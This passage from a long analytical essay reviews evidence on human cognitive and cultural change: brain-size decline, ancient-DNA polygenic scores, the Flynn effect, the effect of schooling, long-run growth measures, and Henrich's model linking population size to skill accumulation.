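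A newer candidate is the gene TKTL1. The version most living people carry differs from the Neanderthal one by a single amino acid in the resulting protein. Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported in 2022 that putting the modern version into mouse and ferret embryos produced more of the stem cells that make neurons. Critics replied the next year that some living people carry the archaic version. If those people think normally, the modern version can't be essential to a modern mind, though it could still have a small effect. Experiments on embryos also can't show how a gene affects adult reasoning.

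### When symbols appeared

Changes in the brain match the archaeology only loosely. The first stone tools appeared without visible brain growth. The best match is with *Homo heidelbergensis*, because Tattersall and colleagues date the first throwing spears, tools with handles and built shelters to its time. Weber sees brains and culture growing in parallel for the last two million years. But any two things that increased over that period would appear to move together, and Weber accepts that nobody has a scale for measuring cultural complexity.

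Pigments, beads and engravings belong mostly to the last 300,000 years, when brain volume was changing little. The archaeologist Richard Klein, among others, attributes fully modern behaviour to a late genetic change, which he dates to about 50,000 years ago. In *The revolution that wasn't*, McBrearty and Brooks (2000) countered that the supposed revolution came from treating Europe's archaeological record as representative of all humans. They found that the behaviours involved, including making blades and bone tools, fishing, long-distance exchange and pigment use, appeared in Africa at widely separated places and times, many of them tens of thousands of years earlier than in Europe.

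Later finds have mostly strengthened their case. People at Olorgesailie in Kenya worked pigment and brought in obsidian from tens of kilometres away about 300,000 years ago. Shell beads from Bizmoune Cave in Morocco are more than 140,000 years old. People at Blombos Cave in South Africa engraved patterns on ochre about 75,000 years ago. All of these come well before Klein's date.

Tattersall and colleagues take a position in between. They think that the brain was reorganised when *Homo sapiens* appeared, by about 230,000 years ago, but that people only began to use it for symbols around 100,000 years ago, after they invented language. They compare this to birds, which had feathers long before they flew. Miyagawa and colleagues propose a similar sequence, but this is not independent support because Tattersall is one of them. The idea explains why changes in skulls don't match the appearance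 of symbols in time, but it is hard to test because almost any delay between a new brain and new behaviour would fit.

Archaeological evidence now favours the view that symbolic behaviour developed gradually and unevenly across Africa, rather than through a late mutation. Engravings and beads appear in southern Africa, become rare for thousands of years and then return. A mutation that made everyone capable of using symbols would have persisted through that interval. Some of the gaps may exist only because archaeologists haven't found the right sites. Many small genetic changes could also have spread during the same period without leaving a trace in tools or skulls.

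## How much individual ability has changed since farming

Skulls and ancient DNA suggest that innate ability may have changed since farming began, though Vinding and Yudkowsky both treat it as roughly fixed. Test scores, which cover only the last century or so, have changed far too fast for genes to be the cause.

### Whether brains shrank

If anything, skull measurements suggest a decline in individual ability. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) collected 985 braincase volumes from the last ten million years, 699 of them from people who lived after the last Ice Age. They fitted a series of straight lines to the data and used a computer to find the dates at which the slope changed. The first two changes, 2.1 and 1.5 million years ago, came during the long period when brains were growing. The third came about 3,000 years ago, when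 volume began to fall about 50 times as fast as it had ever risen. The slope they report amounts to a loss of about 11 per cent since then.

"When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?" suggests that brains shrank because people needed less from them. Once a society could store knowledge outside people's heads and make decisions as a group, a large brain may no longer have been worth the energy it used. The paper compares human societies to ant colonies, which solve problems that no single ant could. If this explanation is right, accumulated tools and institutions have replaced some of what individual brains used to do.

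Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction in brain size?*, reanalysed the same skulls and found no change in brain size in 30,000 years. They object that more than half of the skulls date from the last hundred years, while only 23 date from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, when the fall supposedly began. Those 23 come from places as far apart as Algeria, England and China, where farming and states arrived at different times. When Villmoare and Grabowski kept only *Homo sapiens* and averaged the skulls century by century, so that the many recent skulls would not dominate the result, the change 3,000 years ago disappeared.

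Their method also gives a century with one skull as much weight as a century with several hundred, so a single unusual skull can hide a trend. They report a nearly identical slope, with the same p-value, for the last 300,000 years and the last 30,000, which suggests an error in one of the two results.

DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023). They dropped a disputed museum collection and added 15 skulls from the thinly covered period. In the revised data, Ice Age *Homo sapiens* skulls average 1,458 ml, compared with 1,328 ml for people today when each continent is weighted by its population. They put the fall at 100 to 150 ml, or about one standard deviation, so the average brain today would have been larger than only about one in six Ice Age brains. They also list studies going back to 1934 that found a similar decline, including one of more than 14,000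 skulls.

The reply makes a good case that brains shrank, because several separate collections agree. Stringer, in *Why Have Our Brains Started to Shrink?*, says that skeletons from every inhabited continent show the decrease, and *A morphological analysis of the modern human frontal bone from Hahnöfersand, Germany* also finds that frontal bones were smaller on average after the Ice Age than late in it. The case for the date is much weaker and still depends mainly on a few dozen skulls. The reply shows that skulls from before 3,000 years ago are larger on average than later ones, but this would be true even if the whole decrease had happened 8,000 years ago.

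The cause is uncertain for the same reason. Stringer attributes part of the fall to smaller bodies, but DeSilva and colleagues cite a calculation by the anthropologist John Hawks that the loss of about 5 kg in body weight explains only 22 ml. One of the studies they list casts doubt on their own explanation, because it found a 10 per cent fall in a sample from East Asia and Australia. Australia had no states or writing before Europeans arrived, so if brains shrank there, neither can be the whole cause. A model of brain growth in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* produces a decrease without any such cause, but the decrease is only about 20 grams and begins some 180,000 years ago.

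Nobody knows whether the smaller brains worked less well, because brain volume is a weak guide to ability. Technology advanced enormously during the same 10,000 years, as *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* points out, so larger brains did not drive that advance.

### What ancient DNA adds

Ancient DNA provides more direct evidence of inherited change, but researchers can interpret it only by studying living people. They compare the DNA of many thousands of volunteers to find variants that are slightly more common in people with, say, higher test scores. Each variant makes a tiny difference, so they add the differences up to get a total called a polygenic score.

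Suppose each copy of variant A goes with a test result 0.03 units higher, each copy of B with one 0.02 lower, and each copy of C with one 0.01 higher. Someone with two copies of A, one of B and none of C has a score of 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. Real scores add up thousands of variants or more. These scores are predictions based on correlations, so a variant may raise the score because it affects memory, or because it affects health or patience.

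This research often uses years of schooling as a proxy for ability because surveys routinely record them. *Genetic Overlap between General Cognitive Function and Schizophrenia* justifies this by citing a genetic correlation above 0.7 between the two. But people also stay in school for reasons unrelated to ability.

The largest study of this kind is *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), from David Reich's laboratory at Harvard. It examined the DNA of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years, along with that of 6,438 living people. It circulated as a preprint from 2024 and has since appeared in *Nature*.

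Migration makes selection hard to detect. When farmers from the Near East moved into Europe, thousands of variants became more common there at once, whether or not they were useful. Akbari and colleagues therefore asked whether the date at which someone lived helps to predict a variant's frequency once they have allowed for how closely everyone in the sample is related. For each variant they fitted the equation

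ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* + *st* + *g*

where *p* is the variant's frequency, *t* is time in units of two generations (58 years), *α* is a constant and *g* allows for relatedness. The strength of selection is *s*. If it is reliably different from zero, the variant was probably spreading or disappearing because of its effects. Among the clearest cases, the median strength was 0.86 per cent. At that rate, a variant carried on 10 per cent of chromosomes would reach about 33 per cent in 10,000 years.

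They found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly acted, many of them related to immunity. They then applied the same test to polygenic scores.

| What the score predicts today | Change in the average score over 10,000 years, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Lighter skin | +1.80 |
| Household income | +1.12 |
| Intelligence test results | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
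| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Body fat | −1.04 |
| Brain volume | No detectable change |

The scores for income, test results and schooling rose mostly before about 2,000 years ago and have changed little since.

The result for brain volume is only weak evidence in the dispute about skulls. If brains shrank by a full standard deviation because selection favoured smaller ones, this method might have been expected to detect it, since it detected smaller changes in other scores. Perhaps the fall had more to do with diet and growth than with genes, but the score may also be too crude to show a genetic change.

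### How far to trust the scores

A trend in a polygenic score can be spurious, as Akbari and colleagues show with height. The score's change over time was overwhelmingly statistically significant before they corrected for ancestry, but indistinguishable from chance afterward.

They therefore rebuilt the schooling score with data from East Asia, where the pattern of ancestry is unrelated to the one in ancient Europe, and still found the rise. They also used studies that compare members of the same family, which separate the effects of a person's own genes from those of a home that the parents' genes helped to shape. The rise appeared again, but these studies are small and the evidence was weak, with p-values between about 0.015 and 0.03.

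The rise is therefore probably real, but it's much less clear what selection was favouring. Intelligence tests and household income in the modern sense did not exist in the Bronze Age. The variants that raise these scores overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk of diabetes, so selection may have been acting on metabolism. Akbari and colleagues also split the schooling score into a part linked to cognitive ability and a part linked to other traits. They found that both had risen but could not show that one had risen more than the other.

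The scores also depend on the society the data came from. *Genetic effects on educational attainment in Hungary* found signs that, after Communism fell, genetic differences had somewhat more influence on how long people stayed in education, although the sample was too small to be sure. If a change of government can affect what a score predicts, a score based on data about modern schooling may predict very little about a farmer 6,000 years ago.

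For similar reasons, these scores give no basis for ranking living populations. Most of the weights come from people of European descent, and they predict less well in other groups because the variants and their surroundings differ. As the height result shows, two groups' average scores can differ because of ancestry alone, without selection for the trait.

The evidence also comes mostly from Europe, as Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) note in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*. They analysed DNA from 7,244 people from five world regions and found 31 clear signs of selection on individual variants. Nobody yet knows whether the genetic scores for schooling or test results followed the same course outside West Eurasia.

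Selection can also reverse direction. Akbari and colleagues note that selection lowered the score for schooling in Iceland over the last century, as Augustine Kong and colleagues described in 2017. People with higher scores had fewer children. The pattern varies between countries and sexes. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that education and number of children are related in opposite ways in men and women in Estonia, as in several other northern countries. Because such trends depend on who has children in a particular century, they can't be projected far into the past or future.

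### Why test scores rose

Intelligence test scores changed far more over the last century than anything seen in ancient DNA. The tests are scaled so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, and testers have to reset the average from time to time because people keep doing better. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* reports that two large reviews, one by Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek, put the rise at about three points per decade.

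Three points per decade comes to 30 over a century. If test scores measured the same thing throughout, the average person of 1900 would score about 70 today, around the level at which psychologists consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Nobody believes that half the population was that impaired, so people must have improved at some of the things the tests measure without becoming that much more able overall.

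IQ gains have differed by type of test. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that gains were about twice as large on tests of reasoning about new problems as on tests of acquired knowledge. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* mentions that vocabulary and abstract reasoning improved while rote calculation got worse. General ability, which psychologists call *g*, is the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. If *g* had risen, the tests that reflect it best should have shown the largest gains. *To g or Not to g?*, a study of children aged 7 to 15, found that those tests did not.

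In several countries scores have since stopped rising or begun to fall. The best evidence on why comes from Norway, where the army tested nearly every young man. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found that among men born between 1962 and 1991, scores rose until about the 1975 birth cohort and then declined.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg compared brothers to test the theory that the decline came from less able people having more children. Full brothers inherit their genes at random from the same two parents, so on average a younger brother should have neither better nor worse genes for test-taking than an older one. If the theory were right, average scores would fall because the mix of families was changing, and brothers would show no trend. But the rise and the fall both appeared among brothers. They also found that less able men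 had fewer children than others. They conclude that genes played a negligible part, but their data don't show which changes in the environment were responsible.

The decline isn't just a result of outdated questions, at least in Germany. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects* compared German secondary school students between 2012 and 2022 on a reasoning task with shapes, and found that scores fell even though the task worked the same way for each group. This kind of reasoning had improved most during the twentieth century.

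### What a year of school does

Schooling is the best-tested cause of higher scores. People who do well on tests tend to stay in school longer, so a simple comparison can't show which causes which. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, pooled studies that got around this problem in three ways. They included 142 estimates from more than 600,000 people, according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*. The averages below are from their analysis, as reported in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*.

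| Comparison | Gain per extra year of education (IQ points) |
|---|---|
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.23 |
| Pupils with and without an extra year of basic schooling required by law | 2.06 |
| People with more and less education who had similar scores earlier in life | 1.20 |

The last row is the least reliable, because tests measure ability imperfectly. Suppose two teenagers both score 105, but one had a lucky day and the other an unlucky one. The unlucky one is more able and more likely to go to university. When that student does better on a later test, the gain looks like an effect of university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that this measurement error may explain much of the apparent benefit of higher education.

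The other two rows are much harder to explain away. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different districts. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study of over 100,000 men that compared districts before and after the change. Each added year raised scores at about age 19 by 3.7 points. The boys hadn't chosen the extra schooling, and it didn't change their genes.

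Schooling could account for a good part of the Flynn effect. If a country's average education rose by six years over a century, and each year added two IQ points, schooling would have added 12 of the 30 points. Better nutrition and medicine are the other leading candidates. None of these explains the recent declines very well, because rich countries haven't cut back on any of them.

*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests how school might do this. Pupils learn facts and strategies for solving problems and taking tests, and lessons may require more memory and reasoning than most of what they would otherwise be doing. Some of the gain is therefore skill at taking tests, but some is useful elsewhere, since a person who has learned to handle abstract categories can use them at work.

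Like learning to read, schooling changes how individuals think without changing their innate ability. When a parliament lengthens compulsory education and the next generation reasons better on tests, an institution has produced the improvement. Schooling is therefore a partial exception to Yudkowsky's claim that people could not use their discoveries to get better ways of thinking. Although people could not redesign their brains, they built schools, and some pupils later made discoveries that improved what the next pupils learned.

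That is a weak and slow kind of recursive improvement, because each child takes a decade or more to educate. It also seems to have limits. The gain from another year of school appears to shrink at higher levels, and the Norwegian scores fell while the country remained rich and well educated.

### The largest innate change anyone can claim

If the rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score for intelligence tests over 10,000 years reflected an equal rise in innate ability, it would be worth about 11 IQ points. IQ scores rose by as much in under four decades during the Flynn effect, and about five extra years of basic schooling would raise them by the same amount.

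Eleven points could be far too high, because the 0.74 is measured in standard deviations of the polygenic score, which predicts only part of the variation in test results. If the score accounts for a tenth of that variation, its correlation with the results is about 0.32, and the predicted gain is 3.5 points. But selection may also have favoured helpful variants that the score leaves out, so the real change could have been larger than 11 points. Doubling the figure to 22 leaves a fair margin for this.

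Even an 11-point rise could have mattered to a society that depended on a few exceptional people for its inventions. If test results follow a bell curve, about one person in 740 scores above 145. If the average were 11 points lower, only about one in 11,000 would. The rise would have made such people about fifteen times as common, and a 22-point rise would have made them over 300 times as common. So a change in innate ability might have contributed to the growth of technology between the first farms and the Roman Empire. But farming and town life may have driven the selection for that ability, which would make its effect hard to separate from theirs.

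The rise in scores can't explain much of what came later. The scores had mostly stopped rising by about 2,000 years ago, while most of the growth in output and energy use came in the last 250. Even if the scores had kept rising at their average rate, they would have gained less than a third of a point in those 250 years. Industry also spread to countries such as Japan within a few decades, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause. A change in West Eurasia also can't explain why people in China, New Guinea and the Americas took up farming independently.

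The claim that people have stayed the same for 10,000 years is therefore too strong, but it is a good approximation for the industrial period. The possible change of eleven points is also no larger than an ordinary difference between two coworkers. Even an exact measurement of its effect on technology would be a poor guide to the effect of a mind that differed from ours as much as ours differs from a chimpanzee's.

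## How fast tools, knowledge and institutions have grown

However much innate ability changed after farming began, accumulated capability grew far more. How much more depends on the measure. Researchers have measured the number of steps in making a tool, the energy people use, the size of states, the price of light and the value of output. By all of these measures, capability grew very slowly for most of the past, and by those that extend to the present, it grew quickly in the last two centuries. Researchers disagree about how much it grew in between.

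### Steps in making a stone tool

Stone tools provide the longest record, because wood, hide and fibre usually rot. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, divided the making of each type of tool into steps. According to Scientific American, a sharpened flake from Ethiopia, 2.6 million years old, took three steps to make, while a blade from Finland, about 10,000 years old, took 19.

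A toolmaker could discover some of these steps alone. To find out how many, Paige and Perreault set a baseline for what is possible without cumulative culture, using tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, stones chipped by people with no experience, and flakes struck at random. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports the results for three periods.

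| Years ago | Steps per tool | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 1.8 million | 1 to 6 | Within it |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4 to 7 | Overlaps it and slightly exceeds it |
| After 600,000 | 5 to 18 | Rises far above it |

(The Finnish blade has one step more than this range allows, which makes no difference to the argument.)

Paige and Perreault conclude that cumulative culture began around 600,000 years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the earliest evidence to between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. It cites experiments in which people today tried to learn ancient techniques. Many of these techniques, especially fixing a stone point to a shaft with adhesive, would be difficult or impossible to learn alone or just by watching.

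The historian Ian Morris is more cautious in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (2022). He finds the case for cumulative culture compelling only from about 300,000 years ago, when the Levallois method became established. This method gives a toolmaker more control over a tool's shape and wastes less stone, but Morris failed at it for a long time as a student. He thinks earlier improvements came so slowly that they could reflect the gradual evolution of brains.

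We can't answer that question from the step counts, because the larger brain of *Homo heidelbergensis* appeared at about the same time. Brains and techniques may therefore have improved together.

The baseline could also mislead in either direction. The experiments used beginners, and someone who had worked stone every day for 20 years might get well past the baseline without a teacher. Early toolmakers may also have taught one another techniques simple enough to invent alone. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap between dated African sites long enough to suggest that people ever lost the knowledge of how to make stone tools. That is consistent with people learning from one another without a break, but also with a technique so easy that people soon reinvented it whenever they lost it.

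Counting steps may not be the right way to measure complexity. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* argues for measuring how far the steps depend on one another. In the oldest common stone industry, striking off a flake involved actions nested four levels deep. Later toolmakers prepared the surface before striking it, which made six levels. By that measure the change is more than one extra step, because the success of the blow now depended on the preparation. A later paper, *Complexity and technological evolution*, found no dataset good enough to test whether technology in general becomes more complex.

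### Energy per person

Morris's main measure is the energy people capture from their surroundings, including food, animal feed, fuel and raw materials such as timber and wool. A person needs about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day (the "calories" on food packets) and can't eat much more than 3,000 for long without harm. Most growth in energy capture therefore has to come from sources other than food, or from food that takes more energy to produce, such as meat. An animal eats about ten calories of feed for each calorie of meat it provides.

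*Social Development* (Morris 2010) gives estimates for the "Western core", the most developed region among the societies descended from the first farmers of the Near East.

| Date | Kilocalories per person per day |
|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4,000 |
| 5000 BCE | 8,000 |
| 1 CE | 31,000 |
| 700 CE | 25,000 |
| 1700 | 32,000 |
| 1800 | 38,000 |
| 1900 | 92,000 |
| 2000 | 230,000 |

These figures track the leading region at each date rather than a single population, so the world average would be lower. That region, the core, lay in the Near East for most of the period, widened to include Italy under Rome, later moved to north-western Europe and was in North America by 2000.

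By these estimates, energy per person rose about nine and a half times before 1800 and six times afterwards. The economic historian Gregory Clark claims instead that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person 100,000 years earlier. They disagree partly because Clark emphasises food, while Morris also counts housing and household goods. When farmers grew more food, populations tended to grow until they had used up the surplus, so diets improved little. Europeans were about as tall in 1700 as in 1400. But they had better houses and more household goods. Morris estimates that people in 1500 had roughly three times as much of such things as people four to six thousand years earlier.

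Clark's point still matters for measuring accumulated capability, because per-person measures leave out population growth. A society that learns to feed twice as many people at the same standard of living has become more capable, though its output per person hasn't changed. By the usual rough estimates, the world's population grew from a few million when farming began to about a billion in 1800.

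Morris's older figures involve much guesswork, as his treatment of Roman Italy shows. Wages recorded in Rome and Pompeii would have bought wheat containing from 12,000 to more than 43,000 kilocalories a day, with an average of about 25,000. Estimates based on economic output put Italy much lower, at 9,370 to 12,712 per working day. Morris argues that the output estimates leave out most of the firewood, building materials and wind and water power that Romans used. He relies more on archaeology, including the size of houses, the number of shipwrecks and the lead pollution from smelting, and settles on 31,000. His argument about firewood is good, but none of the archaeological evidence leads directly to a number.

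For other dates he reasons from the figures before and after. He puts north-western Europe at 32,000 in 1700. If the figure had been above 35,000, growth to 38,000 by 1800 would have been too small to supply the expanding industry and transport of the time. If it had been below 30,000, energy use would have grown too slowly after 1400 to explain how much trade and farming expanded. He thinks his estimate is probably within 10 per cent. But because each figure depends on the ones around it, a mistake at one date can spread to others.

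The recent figures are the most accurate, but they have a different problem. Energy capture doesn't rise when people learn to do more with the same amount of energy. The geoscientist Earl Cook published the first estimates of this kind in 1971, and his figure for North Americans at that time was also 230,000. Energy use per person in the leading region was therefore about the same in 2000 as three decades earlier, although Americans had since acquired personal computers and the internet.

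### An index of social development

Morris combines energy capture with three other measures to make an index of social development, which he defines as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment and get things done. The others are organisation, for which he uses the size of the largest city, the capacity to make war, and information technology, from writing to electronics. The region with the highest value for each in 2000 receives 250 points, and every other score is in proportion. The West's 92,000 kilocalories in 1900, for example, earn

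250 × 92,000 / 230,000 = 100 points.

The maximum score for 2000 is therefore 1,000 points, but Morris expects both West and East to reach at least 5,000 by 2100.

Morris admits that he gives the four parts equal weight only because no other weighting is obviously right. Scaling everything to the year 2000 also has a large effect, because a Roman legion or library scores almost nothing beside nuclear weapons or the internet. His figures for Western settlements begin only in 8000 BCE, and those for war and information begin later still. So for the first 6,000 years, the Western index is his energy estimate on another scale, and it can't serve as independent evidence of growth in that period.

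People became far better at living under one government without becoming much richer. In his separate figures for organisation, Morris estimates that the population of the largest states grew thirtyfold between 1000 BCE and 1350 CE. Average incomes probably rose by less than half between 1000 BCE and 175 CE, and then lost some of that gain.

This growth was very uneven. Around 1 BCE the Roman and Han Chinese empires each had at least 60 million subjects, while the Zapotec and Moche states in the Americas were barely a tenth as large. Rome had about a million inhabitants, while no ancient American city had more than 100,000. Morris attributes much of the difference to the lack of large domestic animals in the Americas, where farmers had no oxen to pull ploughs. The resources available to a society could therefore greatly affect how fast its accumulated capability grew.

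### Writing, money and government

Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological information, covers institutions more directly. *Rise of the war machines* explains that researchers chose a sample of regions around the world, each about 100 kilometres square, and recorded details of the political units that controlled them over time, from independent villages to empires. Historians and archaeologists help check the entries, which can record uncertainty and disagreement.

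Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, studied 414 societies from 30 regions over the last 10,000 years. They grouped 51 variables into nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of government, writing and money. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the characteristics that best captures the differences between societies. This single sum accounted for about three-quarters of the variation, so a society with a large population was also likely to have officials, written records and money, whichever continent it was on.

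Not all societies fit this pattern. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* notes that productive farming, cities, political hierarchy and great inequality often occur together, but not always. The single scale may also partly result from the method. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, analysed an improved version of the data on 271 societies and found two distinct groups, which they divided into five smaller ones. If most societies belong to one of two groups, a line between them will capture most of the variation, even if few societies moved smoothly along it.

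We also cannot calculate a growth rate from Seshat's scores because, like chess ratings, they have no natural zero. The data are better evidence that institutions developed along similar lines in distant places than of how fast they grew.

### The price of light

All these measures compare things that changed in kind. The economist William Nordhaus avoided this problem by choosing light, a service that has stayed the same. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), he calculated how long an ordinary worker had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light. A 60-watt incandescent bulb gives that much in about an hour and a quarter.

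For early periods he had to take some of the measurements himself, so he burned wood in a fireplace and sesame oil in a Roman lamp and recorded the light with a meter. By his estimates, a Babylonian in 1750 BCE had to work about 41 hours to earn the light, an English worker with tallow candles in 1800 had to work about 5.4 hours, and an American with a compact fluorescent bulb in 1992 had to work less than half a second.

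The cost of light fell nearly eightfold in the 3,500 years before 1800 and about 45,000-fold between 1800 and 1992. A lumen-hour is the same amount of light now as it was in Babylon, which makes this the cleanest comparison of all. But lighting improved unusually fast. A haircut takes a barber about as long as it did in 1800, so using haircuts as the fixed service would show very little progress.

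### Output per person

Economists usually measure growth by output per person. The standard long series comes from Angus Maddison, who estimated national incomes for periods before governments recorded them. His figures are in international dollars, a hypothetical unit with the buying power of one American dollar in 1990. In his 2003 edition, world output per person rises from $667 in 1820 to $6,049 in 2001. The population grew about sixfold in the same period, so total output grew more than fiftyfold.

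Growth was much slower before that, even in places that did well. Morris quotes Maddison's estimates for western Europe, which rise from $798 in 1500 to $1,032 in 1700. The economist Robert Lucas puts incomes in all traditional farming societies at the equivalent of $400 to $800 a year. Such early figures are largely judgements about how close people lived to subsistence, so a historian who assumes that nearly everyone was near the minimum will find little growth.

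The modern figures, by contrast, probably miss some of the growth. Statisticians adjust for changes in prices, but antibiotics and telephone calls did not exist in 1820, so they had no price to compare. Nordhaus found that conventional methods had overstated the rise in the price of light by roughly a thousandfold since 1800, because they compared the prices of candles, gas and bulbs without fully counting how much more light people got. Price rises are overstated for many other goods too, though few can have changed as much as lighting.

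### Putting the growth rates together

To compare measures that cover such different lengths of time, we can calculate an average growth rate for each:

growth rate = ln(end value / starting value) / number of years

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing ln 2 (about 0.693) by the growth rate gives the quantity's doubling time at that rate.

Brain volume roughly tripled in three million years. Dividing the natural logarithm of 3, 1.0986, by 3,000,000 gives an average growth rate of 0.000000366, or about 0.00004 per cent, a year. At that rate, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.000000366, or about 1.9 million years.

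World output per person grew by a factor of 6,049 / 667, or 9.07, in 181 years. Dividing the natural logarithm of 9.07, which is 2.205, by 181 gives a growth rate of about 1.22 per cent a year and a doubling time of 57 years. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Measure | Period | Change | Growth per year (%) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | Last 3 million years | × 3 | 0.00004 | 1.9 million |
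| Steps in a stone tool | 2.6 million to 10,000 years ago | 3 to 19 | 0.00007 | 970,000 |
| Energy per person (Cook) | 2 million years ago to 1970s | 2,000 to 230,000 kcal a day | 0.0002 | 290,000 |
| Energy per person (Western core) | 14,000 BCE to 1 CE | 4,000 to 31,000 kcal a day | 0.015 | 4,700 |
| Energy per person (Western core) | 1 CE to 1800 | 31,000 to 38,000 kcal a day | 0.011 | 6,100 |
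| Energy per person (Western core) | 1800 to 2000 | 38,000 to 230,000 kcal a day | 0.9 | 77 |
| Population of the largest states | 1000 BCE to 1350 CE | × 30 | 0.14 | 480 |
| Output per person (western Europe) | 1500 to 1700 | $798 to $1,032 | 0.13 | 540 |
| Output per person (world) | 1820 to 2001 | $667 to $6,049 | 1.2 | 57 |
| Light bought with an hour's work | 1800 to 1992 | × 45,000 | 5.6 | 12 |

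The rows use different units, so they measure different kinds of growth. A brain that is 1 per cent larger does not think 1 per cent better, and a tool that takes twice as many steps need not be twice as useful. The last two rows cover nearly the same years, but one rate is more than four times the other.

Many of the early values are guesses, and some of the rates depend heavily on them. If the highest output-based estimate for Roman Italy, 12,712 kilocalories, were right instead of Morris's 31,000, growth up to Roman times would fall from 0.015 to 0.008 per cent a year, and growth from then until 1800 would rise from 0.011 to 0.061 per cent. The later period would then have the faster growth instead of the slower. An error of the same proportion at every date would not change the rates, because it cancels when we divide the end value by the starting value. Cook's row is the least reliable,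 since he gave no sources for his figures.

Average rates also hide bursts and losses. Energy per person in the Western core grew by an average of 0.011 per cent a year, but it fell by about a fifth between 100 and 700 CE and did not pass its Roman peak until about 1700. Similarly, the average rate for stone tools covers 2.6 million years, but most of the increase came in the last 600,000.

How much faster output or energy use has grown than brain volume depends on the periods compared. World output per person has grown about 33,000 times as fast as brain volume did, but that ratio compares two centuries of industry with three million years of evolution, so it doesn't show that brain growth mattered little. Over the two million years covered by Cook's estimates, energy use per person grew only about six times as fast as brain volume. The ratio is much smaller because nearly all the growth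 in energy use came at the very end of that period, after brains had stopped growing.

Even a ratio for matching periods wouldn't show which change mattered more. Warming a frozen pond by one degree can melt it, while the next twenty degrees change it much less. Similarly, a modest change in the brain could have made language and teaching possible, which could then have led to the large changes in tools.

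## Whether brains or connected populations drive accumulation

To tell whether people accumulated so much because their brains improved or because more of them learned from one another, we need comparisons in which only one of these differs. Populations on different islands have much the same innate ability, but some are hundreds of times larger than others. Apes and human children have different brains, but psychologists can give them the same problems.

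### Henrich's model of copying

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the best-known argument that population size drives accumulation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). He imagines *N* people who practise a skill such as making nets. In each generation, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the generation before. When the skill is hard to copy, most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few end up better through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment. The next generation then copies the best of them.

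In Henrich's model of copying, the typical learner falls short of the teacher by an amount *α*, and *β* measures how widely learners' results vary. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side.

This curve has two useful properties. Its mean is *εβ* above its peak, where *ε* is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The best of *N* people drawn from it is, on average, *β* ln *N* above the mean. The teacher is therefore *β* ln *N* better than the average of her own generation, while her learners average *α* − *εβ* worse than she is. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the change in average skill over one generation:

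change in mean skill = −*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)

Skill holds steady when this equals zero, which happens when ln *N* = *α*/*β* − *ε*. The critical population is therefore

*N*\* = e^(*α*/*β* − *ε*)

If *α*/*β* is 7, the critical population is e^6.423, or about 616 people. Average skill rises in a larger group and falls in a smaller one, where lucky copies are too rare to make up for the poor ones.

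| Difficulty of copying (*α*/*β*) | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 226 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,670 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

A small population can lose its most difficult skills while its simple ones get better. If a population falls from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill with a ratio of 7 keeps improving, only more slowly, but one with a ratio of 8 stops improving and starts to decay. Henrich expects the decay to continue until people settle on something easier to copy, such as a plain spear instead of a barbed one.

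*N* is the number of people who learn from one another, which may be larger or smaller than the population of a village. More variety among copies (a larger *β*) also helps, because it makes the exceptional ones better. A large group of AI agents would gain little in this way if they were copies of one model and all made the same mistakes. Extra people bring diminishing returns, because each doubling of *N* adds the same 0.69*β* to the rate of improvement. Going from 500 learners to 1,000 therefore helps as much as going from five million to ten million.

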